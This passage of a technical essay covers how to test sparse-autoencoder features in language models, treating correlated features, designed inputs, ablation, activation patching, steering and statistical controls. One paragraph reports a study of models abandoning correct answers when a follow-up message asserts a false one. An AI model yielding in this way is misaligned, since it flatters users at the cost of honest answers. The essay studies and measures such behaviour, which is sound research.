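$$\mathrm{share}_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in G}\mathrm{VIP}_j^2 .$$

When every feature belongs to exactly one group, the shares add up to 1. This solves the problem with feature splitting, because four split features with covariances of 0.1 together contribute as much ($4 \times 0.1^2$) as one feature with a covariance of 0.2. However, five copies of one column count five times, so the measure gives more weight to concepts that the dictionary repeats.

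A better check is to remove the whole group, refit the probe and measure how much accuracy it loses on held-out articles. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, removing the sentence feature doesn't reduce accuracy, and removing the legal feature eliminates only 19 per cent of the predictable variance, because the sentence feature carries most of the same information. Removing both eliminates all the predictable variance. Testing the features separately would therefore badly understate the importance of what they share. In a table with thousands of columns, features outside the group may also compensate for its removal, so a small loss doesn't prove that the group is irrelevant.

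The grouping also needs validation because it depends on the correlation threshold and the articles. Like any other modelling choice, the grouping should be made using only the training folds.

Comparing rankings across dictionaries requires something other than feature numbers. One possibility is to compare the spaces that the top ten decoder directions span. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span these spaces for two autoencoders, their overlap is

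$$\frac{1}{10}\,\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gemma 2B's activation vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so two random ten-dimensional spaces would overlap by only about 0.005. An overlap of 0.8 would be good evidence that two probes had found the same information, even if none of their features matched.

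Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of agreement among unstable features. Individual features rarely reappeared from one autoencoder to another, but together they covered similar parts of the activation space. The researchers suggest that each autoencoder divides a shared region differently. But the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical vector. Finding the same region twice therefore supports a claim about the region but gives little evidence about any concept within it.

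They also tried to make the dictionary more stable by pooling features from many autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, and using the features most likely to reappear as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A feature table built this way should give rankings that other researchers can reproduce more easily, but it would still have the correlations that come from the texts.

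## Designing inputs that separate correlated features

Researchers who resample articles or retrain dictionaries are still limited to the texts they collected, in which legal vocabulary and long sentences may always occur together. Chemists with the same problem often prepare new samples.

### Calibration mixtures

*Introduction to multivariate calibration in analytical chemistry* illustrates the problem with mixtures of acetone and methanol. If every training mixture with more acetone also has more methanol, nobody can tell which of them changed the spectrum. Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, but testing on a sample with a lot of acetone and little methanol will. Mixing the training samples so that the two concentrations are uncorrelated prevents it.

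The paper compares two sets of 25 mixtures of ten polyaromatic hydrocarbons. In set A, no two concentrations are correlated. In set B many are, and the correlation between acenaphthylene and phenanthrene is −0.9. The errors for acenaphthylene, as a percentage of its mean concentration, were:

| PLS model fitted to | Error in cross-validation | Error on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Set A (uncorrelated) | 33.7 | 35.8 |
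| Set B (correlated) | 27.9 | 49.1 |

A chemist who looked only at cross-validation would have chosen set B.

Trying every combination of ten compounds at five concentrations would take nearly ten million mixtures. But 25 well-chosen mixtures are enough to keep the concentrations of up to twelve compounds uncorrelated, as long as their contributions to the spectrum are additive.

The paper also warns that many users confuse uncorrelated concentrations with dissimilar spectra. The compounds in set A absorb light at many of the same wavelengths, so neighbouring columns of the data are still correlated. In a language model, the concepts in a text correspond to the compounds, and the features correspond to the wavelengths. Designing the texts can make the concepts independent, but many features will remain correlated.

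### A 2×2 design

Suppose that a model summarises articles less faithfully when they contain an unfamiliar name and when they are long. In a collection of articles, 40 per cent have both properties, 40 per cent have neither, and 10 per cent have each one alone. The correlation between the properties is then 0.6. Suppose also that the mean hallucination scores are:

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
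| Familiar name | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar name | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In this collection, long articles average 0.54 and short ones 0.24. The difference of 0.30 exaggerates the effect of length, because most of the long articles also contain an unfamiliar name.

In a 2×2 design, researchers write four versions of each article, one for each cell of the table. Name and length are then uncorrelated, and the average effect of each is easy to calculate:

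$$\text{name} = \tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.20)+(0.60-0.30)\big] = 0.25,$$

$$\text{length} = \tfrac12\big[(0.30-0.20)+(0.60-0.40)\big] = 0.15 .$$

So length accounts for only half of the difference between long and short articles in the collection. Length and name familiarity also interact, since an unfamiliar name adds 0.30 to the score in a long text but only 0.20 in a short one.

A fifth of the articles in the original collection have one property without the other, so a regression on that collection could recover the same numbers if nothing else differed between the cells. But articles with unfamiliar names may also cover different subjects or come from different publishers. Four versions of one article have the same subject and publisher, so these differences cancel.

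Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect equally precisely. If the scores of individual versions vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ after allowing for these effects and for differences between articles, then $n$ articles give a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for each average effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 100 articles, the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.06. The effects of name and length would be clear, but an interaction of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

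According to the textbook page *Analysis of designed experiments using PLS models*, ordinary least squares is adequate for data from designed experiments because the columns are independent. Interactions are added as extra columns, each the product of two or more factors. The usual reason for choosing partial least squares (PLS), correlated columns, therefore doesn't apply as long as the columns are the designed concepts and not the features.

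### Moving along a component

Factories can rarely run experiments like this. Yacoub and MacGregor point out in *Product optimization and control in the latent variable space* that a working plant's settings are often highly correlated because of how the plant operates. Process engineers have therefore asked what they can learn from routine records.

MacGregor and Cinar, in *Monitoring, Fault Diagnosis, Fault-Tolerant Control and Optimization*, distinguish passive uses of a model, such as alarms, from active uses, such as choosing new settings. An alarm only needs new data to follow the old pattern, but choosing new settings requires a causal model. If a setting never varied independently, the records cannot show its separate effect. MacGregor and Cinar still hold that partial least squares (PLS) gives a causal model of the components. To use it, an engineer has to move many settings together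 in the combinations the components describe.

This argument works under one condition. Suppose that the outcome is $y = \sum_j b_j x_j + e$, where $b_j$ is the causal effect of setting $j$ and $e$ is everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose also that the settings have only ever moved together, so that $x_j = p_j t$. Then

$$y = t \sum_j b_j p_j + e .$$

If $e$ is unrelated to $t$, a regression of $y$ on $t$ correctly estimates $\sum_j b_j p_j$, the effect of moving all the settings together, but the separate effects $b_j$ remain unknown. For this reason, MacGregor (2008) says in *Latent Variable Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that engineers need designed experiments to learn the effects of individual variables.

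MacGregor and Cinar describe an injection-moulding plant where changes in raw materials and weather kept disturbing ten measures of quality. Yacoub and MacGregor fitted a nonlinear PLS model with four components and used it to choose new settings whenever quality drifted. They required the new settings to keep the component values within their usual range. They also kept the squared prediction error (SPE) close to zero, so the settings had to fit the old pattern of correlations. The system could correct the process within one injection period, and it ran for many years. It probably helped that the model included the raw materials and weather, and that its data came from periods when operators were trying out new settings.

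The limit on SPE would exclude many changes to a single feature. The legal and sentence features have a correlation of 0.9, and in a one-component model their SPE averages 0.10 across articles. If both features start at their average values, raising only the legal feature by one unit gives an SPE of 0.50.

The argument fails when $e$ is related to $t$, which often happens in a factory because operators respond to problems. Suppose that $y = x + d$, where $d$ is a disturbance, and that the operators counteract most of it by setting $x = -0.8d$. The records then satisfy $y = -0.25x$. An engineer who relied on them would conclude that raising $x$ lowers $y$, when it raises it.

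Jaeckle's 1998 thesis, *Product and Process Improvement Using Latent Variable Methods*, supervised by MacGregor, identifies such feedback as the main obstacle to learning from normal operating data. It concludes that using the data to optimise a process would be feasible "only in exceptional circumstances". In the same year, Jaeckle and MacGregor proposed applying PLS-type models to records from a range of existing products to find operating conditions for a new one (*Product design through multivariate statistical analysis of process data*). Such records are more promising because a plant deliberately changes its settings to make different products.

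Palací-López, Borràs-Ferrís and colleagues (2020) claim more broadly in *Multivariate Six Sigma* that PLS gives causal models even from routine data, because it models the inputs as well as the outcome. That isn't a sufficient reason. Modelling the inputs helps PLS arrive at a single solution, but that solution can still reflect a hidden common cause. If the legal and sentence features merely read out an upstream quantity, moving both together won't change the outcome.

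Changing one variable can have a different effect from changing several together, as happened at a steel plant. In *Observational process data analytics using causal inference*, Yang and Bequette (2022) analysed two years of the plant's records to find out why solids were clogging the flow of liquid steel. Clogging was less common when the plant added more scrap, although engineers expected scrap to make it worse. To reach a target temperature, the plant used scrap to cool the steel and aluminium to heat it, so batches with more scrap tended to have less aluminium, and aluminium oxide is one of the main components of the clogs. When Yang and Bequette included both materials in the regression, the coefficient for scrap became positive. Adding scrap while reducing aluminium might well prevent clogs, but adding scrap alone would probably cause them. This correction assumes that the target temperature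 affects clogging only through these two materials.

Researchers have less direct control over features than operators have over a plant's settings. When researchers collect a feature table, they can set only the text, and the network and autoencoder calculate the feature values from it.

### Crossed prompts and minimal pairs

*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why the choice of text matters. It fits partial least squares probes to models' representations of people and places. In one case, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. The paper takes this as a sign that the model doesn't clearly separate the two attributes. But people born in the same year tend to start work at about the same time, so the correlation in the data could produce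 this result even if the model kept the attributes apart. Examples of people who started work unusually early or late would help distinguish these explanations.

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) extends this to groups of four, crossing two factors while keeping the surrounding context fixed. The paper tests GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one task the factors are attributes of two entities, and in another they are grammatical number. Each combination of attributes appears with two kinds of query, giving eight conditions, so effects common to both queries can be separated from effects that depend on the query. The test uses different names from those used to fit directions in the activations, so a direction can't score well by matching particular names.

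Inputs meant to differ in one feature can easily differ in another by accident. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a follow-up message suggests a false one. One message presents the false answer as correct. Another attributes it to a previous answer and asks the model to verify it independently. Comparing these messages doesn't isolate the effect of assertiveness, because the request to verify also differs. The study therefore includes a 2×2 design that varies assertiveness and the request to verify separately. It uses the same 1,415 observations and repeats the design with three families of wording.

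The format of a question can also be confounded with its content. If the answer to most hard multiple-choice questions is C, a probe may predict errors from the letter. Researchers can prevent this by using one template for every question and rotating the answer options. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* includes controls for format.

Exact counterparts are sometimes impossible to write. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) instead matches sets of prompts on average. For a construct in computer code, it lists surrounding factors, such as variable names, nesting and length, and samples each as often as it occurs in a reference collection. A comparison set has the same mix of these factors but changes the role of the construct. The method records every draw, so researchers can reweight the results for another collection without running the model again. Reweighting is useful when effects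 interact. In the example with names and lengths, an unfamiliar name adds 0.25 on average when half the texts are long, but 0.29 when nine tenths are.

### Pairs that differ in several concepts

Minimal pairs require researchers to know which concepts to vary. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relaxes this requirement. The method uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, such as two product descriptions with different colours and materials but the same shape.

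The method assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts. If $\delta^c$ is the change in concepts between two texts, the change in activations is then

$$\delta^z = A\,\delta^c ,$$

where each column of $A$ is a concept's direction. Concepts that stay the same drop out. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct $\delta^z$ from as few concept changes as possible.

Its success depends on how the concepts vary across pairs. Let $V$ be the set of concepts that ever change, and $S$ the set that can change in a given kind of pair. For every concept $k$, the condition is

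$$\bigcup_{S:\,k \notin S} S = V \setminus \{k\} .$$

In words, every concept other than $k$ must change in some pair where $k$ stays fixed. Suppose the concepts are legal vocabulary, text length and formality. The condition holds if some pairs change only vocabulary and length, some only length and formality, and some only vocabulary and formality, even though no pair changes one concept alone.

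Sparsity then leads the autoencoder to the right directions because the wrong ones need more changes to describe some pairs. Suppose the autoencoder replaced the legal direction with the sum of the legal and length directions. To describe a pair that differed in legal vocabulary and formality but not length, it would have to add this sum, subtract length and add formality, which takes three changes instead of two. If legal vocabulary and length always changed together, the wrong directions would never need more changes than the right ones, so the autoencoder couldn't distinguish them. The position paper by Joshi and colleagues gives sentiment and topic as two concepts that paired texts might never separate.

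Under these and some further assumptions, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale. In the proof, they set the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes, which is normally unknown. In training, they use the absolute sizes of the changes instead of counting them. They also report recovering concepts from several language datasets.

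In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues try to recover only concepts that affect behaviour. In their main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether somebody earns a six-figure salary. It tends to predict yes for doctors and no for painters, but for accountants the prediction depends on gender. The method looks for concepts that can, when changed alone, move an example from one kind of behaviour to another. It assumes that every relevant concept can do this for at least one pair of behaviours.

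On synthetic data with two concepts and a linear mixture, the recovered concepts had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for plain autoencoding. With three concepts and the most complicated mixture, the mean correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the better of two simpler methods. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption in a real case, such as a model's refusals.

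### What designed inputs leave unresolved

Some concepts can't be changed without changing others. Replacing a familiar name with an invented one may also change the number of tokens and make the article contradict the model's training data. Lengthening an article means adding either facts, which gives the model more to summarise, or padding, which makes the facts sparser. If both have the same effect, length is a more plausible explanation than the number of facts or their density.

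*Green Shielding* (2026), which studies how users' wording affects models, avoids factors that depend on other factors. For example, researchers can't vary how confidently a user states a misleading belief unless the prompt contains such a belief. Some factors that had seemed reasonable still proved hard to isolate in the pilot study.

Even a perfect 2×2 design identifies the effect of changing the text, which includes the effects of every feature that responds. If $a$ and $b$ are the two concepts, each coded as −1 or +1, the average value of any feature $j$ in the four cells is

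$$\bar z_j = m_j + \alpha_j a + \beta_j b + \gamma_j ab .$$

After centring, the cell averages of all 16,384 features therefore vary in only three dimensions, which correspond to name, length and their interaction. All features whose averages respond only to length are perfectly collinear in these averages. The design can show that lengthening an article adds 0.15 to its hallucination score, but not which of those features, if any, contribute to that increase.

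Varying more factors in the text can separate some of these features. For example, long articles written in short sentences would separate a feature for text length from one for sentence length. But if two features respond to the same concept, it may be impossible to rewrite the text so that only one of them changes. To find out what either does, researchers then have to keep the text the same and edit the feature while the model runs.

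## Testing features by intervention

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed, and compare the outputs. Most methods make the same kind of edit and differ only in the new value. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, setting it to $z_i^{\text{new}}$ changes the activation vector $x$ to

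$$x' = x + (z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i)\,d_i .$$

| Method | New value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output change when the feature is absent? |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over a dataset | Does the output depend on how far the feature is from its average? |
| Resampled ablation | Its value on a randomly chosen text | Does the output depend on having this text's value and not another's? |
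| Activation patching | Its value on a paired text | Does the feature carry part of the effect of the difference between the two texts? |
| Steering | Its current value plus $\alpha$ | Can a push along this direction change the output? |

This formula keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error, as the Gemma study did. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the error made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations, and that removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. An experiment that leaves out the error measures this disruption together with the feature's effect.

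### Ablation, patching and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning for a neuron or an attention head. For an autoencoder feature, zero means that the feature is inactive, as it is on most tokens, and the mean can be a less typical value. For example, a feature that is active at 10 on one token in a hundred has a mean of 0.1, which it may never take. Resampling uses only real values, but for this feature a random token would supply a zero 99 times in 100.

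Ablation can change an output for many reasons. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it might disturb what the model computes about the landmark, the language or the form of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer patching in activations from a paired prompt such as "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and little else. With the 2×2 articles from the previous section, researchers could copy a feature's value from the version with a familiar name into the version with an unfamiliar one, and see whether the hallucination score falls. The tokens of the two versions have to line up, which is harder to arrange if the unfamiliar name has more tokens. Patching also can't detect a feature that has the same value in both versions, however much the model relies on it.

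Steering can activate a feature where it was absent, so it shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what the feature does in ordinary runs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared steering with ablation in a small artificial network with known features, some of which came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. For five of these pairs, ablating the matching autoencoder feature had no effect, because the autoencoder feature was never active when the true feature was present. Steering along the same direction still changed the output strongly and specifically.

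### Estimating an effect without making the edit

Ablating each of the 16,384 features separately on all 1,006 articles would require generating about 16.5 million summaries. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects first and then ablate only a shortlist of features.

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the next-token prediction directly, rather than through later layers. A language model gives each candidate token $v$ a score, called its logit, by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and a vector $u_v$ specific to that token. Ignoring the final normalisation, a feature contributes $z_i\,(u_v \cdot d_i)$ directly to this logit. The method is of little use for the features in the Gemma table, because an article token contributes directly only to predicting the next token of the article. It can affect the summary only through attention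 in later layers.

Attribution patching takes the later layers into account through a gradient, the rate at which some output measure $m$ changes with the activation. For zero ablation, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i = -z_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m),$$

and a single backward pass through the network provides it for every feature at once. However, $m$ has to change smoothly, and a hallucination score doesn't, since a tiny change in an activation usually leaves every word of the summary as it was. For an invented profit figure, $m$ could be the log probability of the invented figure minus that of the correct one, at the point where Gemma writes it.

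The gradient describes the effect of very small edits, but ablation is often not a small edit. Suppose the probability of inventing the figure is $1/(1+e^{2-z})$, where $z$ is the feature's activation, and $z$ is currently 5. Setting it to zero lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.12, a drop of 0.83. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.23, because the curve is nearly flat at 5.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the estimate:

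$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the edit and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, this raises the predicted drop to 0.74. They also use the size of the new term, relative to the original estimate, as a warning. At a ratio near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and here the ratio is 2.3. The curvature has to come from the whole network downstream of the edit. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the edited neuron itself, the correction made the estimates worse.

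They leave the extra nonlinearity of an autoencoder's encoder to future work. Marks and colleagues did test gradient estimates on autoencoder features and found them accurate in most of Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the old and new values.

### Interchange and causal abstraction

An ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Causal abstraction tests the more specific hypothesis that a component plays the role of a variable in a simple program. Researchers run the network on a base input, replace the component's value with its value from a source input, and check whether the output matches the program's output after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match.

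In the small network that adds three digits, the first unit holds $i+j$, the second holds $i+j+k$, and only the second affects the output. Suppose someone proposes that the network computes $i+j$, stores it in the first unit and then adds $k$. The base input is 1, 2 and 3, and the source input is 4, 5 and 6. If the proposal were right, replacing the first unit's base value with its source value, 9, would change the output to $9+3=12$, but the network still outputs 6. The prediction fails for every pair of inputs in which $i+j$ differs, although a probe can read $i+j$ from that unit perfectly.

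A variable may not correspond to any one neuron or feature in a language model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to learn which direction to swap, adjusting it until the swapped runs give the outputs that the program predicts.

### Features with overlapping directions

Collinearity returns in these experiments when decoder directions overlap. Suppose that features A and B have directions with a cosine of 0.8, and that A is active at 5. Removing A changes the projection on B's direction by

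$$d_B \cdot (-5\,d_A) = -5 \times 0.8 = -4 .$$

A later layer that responds to B's direction then receives a value 4 lower, even though nobody edited B. If the model responds only to B's direction, and does so linearly, ablating A has 80 per cent of the effect of ablating B at the same activation. The experiment would make A look like a cause in its own right.

Overlap also makes the removal incomplete. If B is also active at 5, the projection on A's direction is $5+4=9$, ignoring other features. Setting A to zero still leaves the 4 contributed by B.

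Researchers could avoid the first problem by choosing an edit perpendicular to B's direction. To lower the projection on A by 5, this edit needs a length of

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}} = 8.3$$

instead of 5. The factor of 1.67 is the same one by which a correlation of 0.8 between two columns multiplies the standard error of a regression coefficient. Separating two similar features thus requires more data in a regression and a larger edit in an intervention.

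Steering by adding $\alpha d_A$ moves the projection on B by $0.8\alpha$. *Look Before You Steer* measures the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate on a set of prompts by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients, which the paper attributes to the neighbours moving along with them. If so, a feature can look powerful partly because of its neighbours.

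### Features that can replace each other

Even if two features have perpendicular directions, each can hide the effect of the other. Suppose that A and B both indicate a contract, and that the mean hallucination score is 0.6 with both features intact and 0.2 with both removed. The scores after removing only one depend on how the model uses them:

| How the model uses A and B | Neither removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
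|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both are necessary | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If either one is enough, ablating them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. An experiment that only removes the whole group, as the Gemma study did with its ten features, finds a drop of 0.4 in all three cases. The average effects don't distinguish the cases either, since averaging over whether the other feature is present gives 0.2 for each feature every time. Only the interaction differs. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, calculate it as

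$$\Delta_{AB} = g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing),$$

where $g$ is the output measure when the model keeps the features in brackets. From top to bottom, the table gives −0.4, 0 and 0.4.

Another way to find substitutes is to remove both features and restore one at a time. Restoring either would bring the score back to 0.6 if one is enough, but restoring only one would have no effect if both are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering this difference when choosing between the two procedures. They also describe backup components, which become active when another component fails. In one study, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a single ablation would have shown only about 30 per cent of what the original component contributed.

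Researchers don't have to run every combination of features to estimate their effects. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features on a prompt, which can be present or absent in 65,536 combinations, and ran 384 of them. They fitted a formula to 256 of these and tested it on the other 128. Across 18 model-task pairs, a formula with only individual effects ranked the held-out combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise interactions raised this to 0.996.

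That result suggests that individual effects mostly add up, but the features tested were the most active ones on a single token. The top ten features from a collinear feature table are more likely to include substitutes for one another. For Gemma's worst 252 summaries, an unedited run plus every single and pairwise ablation of those ten would take 56 settings and 14,112 summaries. These tests would still miss a behaviour that any one of three features could sustain.

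### Activations that no text produces

Ablating one of two correlated features can also create a combination that the model never meets. Suppose that the legal and sentence features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and that a contract has both at two standard deviations above average. For standardised values $a$ and $b$, the squared distance from the centre, allowing for the correlation $\rho$, is

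$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2} .$$

The contract's distance is 4.2, and about one article in eight is at least as unusual. Setting only the legal feature to its average raises the distance to 21, which about one article in 37,000 would reach. Setting both features to their averages reduces the distance to zero. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so these odds are only illustrative, but they show why moving correlated features together is often safer.

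Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested mean-difference vectors, autoencoders and a version of DAS, and in each case the resulting activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. But their autoencoder test used plain reconstructions, so it measures the shift caused by leaving out the reconstruction error, not by editing one feature.

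A shift is harmless if the later layers don't respond to it. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate, and Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Suppose that suppressing ten features makes summaries more faithful through such a pathway. It would still be true that suppressing the features improves faithfulness, and that might be enough for an operator. But the result would not show that the features cause hallucination in the unedited model.

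### A dispute about learned directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network in which an unused pathway produces exactly the expected result. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The value $h_1$ follows the input but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input. If we run the network on 1 and copy in the activation from a run on 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet the direction doesn't include $h_3$. The patch reads the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ and writes part of it into $h_2$.

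The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, name one again as the person handing something over, and stop just before the recipient's name. DAS learned a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along it closed 46.7 per cent of the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names, whereas patching the layer's whole activation widened it by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the patch's effect fell to 13.5 per cent. They called such results an interpretability illusion. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, so they did not reject the method in general.

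In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a correct answer. In the small network, patching 5 into a run on 1 along $h_3$ alone gives an output of 5. Without the part of $h_3$ that the output weights cancel, the output is only 1.8, so the one direction that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously right fails the test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that the MLP patches changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, and regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that counting changed answers is too strict when several components contribute to the answer.

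The objection to the test seems right, but we still need to explain why patching part of a layer had a larger effect than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to approximately the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. For the GPT-2 layer, the remainder's effect would be about −55 per cent.

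Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the way researchers train DAS, which usually rewards a larger effect without limit. When they instead trained it to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of patching only the learned part, which is more useful than arguing over what counts as an illusion.

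An autoencoder isn't trained to find features that change the model's output, so testing a single feature avoids this particular bias. Researchers reintroduce the bias if they test thousands of features and report those with the largest effects.

### Random features as a control

Any edit may change a summary, so researchers need to compare the effect of editing the target features with that of editing others. Drawing the others at random is not enough, because most will probably be inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. If 100 of 16,384 features are active on a token, ten random ones have only a 6 per cent chance of including an active one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) matched their random features to the target set only in number. Ablating the random features barely changed the next-token probabilities, so even a small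 effect from the target features would have exceeded theirs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter control, repeating each ablation with 20 sets of other features matched in how often and how strongly they are active. In one test, removing nine target features lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average. With 20 sets, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is $1/21$, or about 0.05, so 99 or more sets would be better. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also measures its controls at the same token positions as its targets.

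Matching features one by one can still leave edits of different sizes, because the size of an edit depends on how the directions overlap. If two features are each active at 5, removing both is an edit of length 7.1 when their directions are perpendicular and 9.5 when the cosine is 0.8. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deals with this by adding random features until the length of the whole edit,

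$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in T} z_i d_i \Big\rVert ,$$

is close to that of the target set $T$.

Accounting for the length of an edit can reverse a comparison between features. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compared rare features in a trained autoencoder with equally rare ones in a randomly generated dictionary. The raw effects of the trained features were about a third smaller, but their effects per unit of edit length were about two thirds larger. In the same paper, the choice of token accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. Researchers should therefore report which tokens they edited and use the same ones for the controls.

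When features are collinear, a useful additional control is to ablate features that correlate strongly with the top ten but are not among them. If ablating them reduces hallucination just as much, the evidence supports a claim about the whole correlated group rather than only the ten features the probe ranked highest.

### Regression to the mean

The control edits must also use the same articles as the target edit. In the Gemma study, the fall from 0.91 to 0.72 in the worst quarter of summaries could have occurred even if the ten features had no specific effect.

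Suppose that the mean over all articles is 0.4, and that any edit of this size changes the summaries enough that the new scores have a correlation of 0.63 with the old ones. Suppose also that the edit leaves the overall mean and spread of the scores unchanged. If the relation between old and new scores is linear, the expected new mean for the selected quarter is

$$0.4 + 0.63 \times (0.91 - 0.4) = 0.72 .$$

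The other 754 articles would start at an average of 0.23 and rise to 0.29, which cancels the improvement exactly. The values 0.4 and 0.63 are assumptions, chosen to show that the published result is compatible with no benefit. If the correlation were 0.9, the selected quarter would fall only to 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 would need another explanation.

A temperature of zero doesn't prevent this, because an edit can change the wording at many points and give the article something close to a new draw. Ablating matched random features on the same 252 articles would show how far their scores fall for this reason. The specific effect is then the difference between the two new means,

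$$\bar h_{\text{random}} - \bar h_{\text{target}} .$$

Running both edits on all 1,006 articles would be better still, because it would also show whether the edits harm summaries that were already good.

Choosing features on the same articles used to test them creates a bias separate from regression to the mean. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this bias by ranking features on one half of their statements and ablating them on the other. The same split would work for the Gemma articles. However, testing only the worst-scoring quarter of the second half would reintroduce regression to the mean, because the unedited scores used to pick those articles would also serve as the baseline.

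### Dose, direction and side effects

If a feature increases hallucination, removing half of its activation should usually do less than removing all of it, and steering it upwards should make summaries worse. *Look Before You Steer* tests only upward steering, with coefficients from 0 to 20. A smooth response across several intervention strengths is more convincing than the effect of one large edit, but it need not continue as the intervention gets stronger. At layer 20, the paper's filter removed about 24 per cent of the outputs as degenerate, for example because the model repeated one token. If strong steering breaks the output on difficult prompts first, such a filter biases the average by leaving an easier set of prompts.

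*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures two other aspects of an edit. Stability is whether steering pushes the model's logits in the same direction in different contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Crowding among decoder directions best predicted these side effects in GPT-2 Small, but other properties mattered more in other models. The cosines between decoder directions therefore can't replace measuring the side effects on their own.

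For a summarisation system, the most important side effects are in the text itself. Tiwari and colleagues found that their model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation. But of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. Counting the valid answers, or even the changed ones, would not have revealed this shift.

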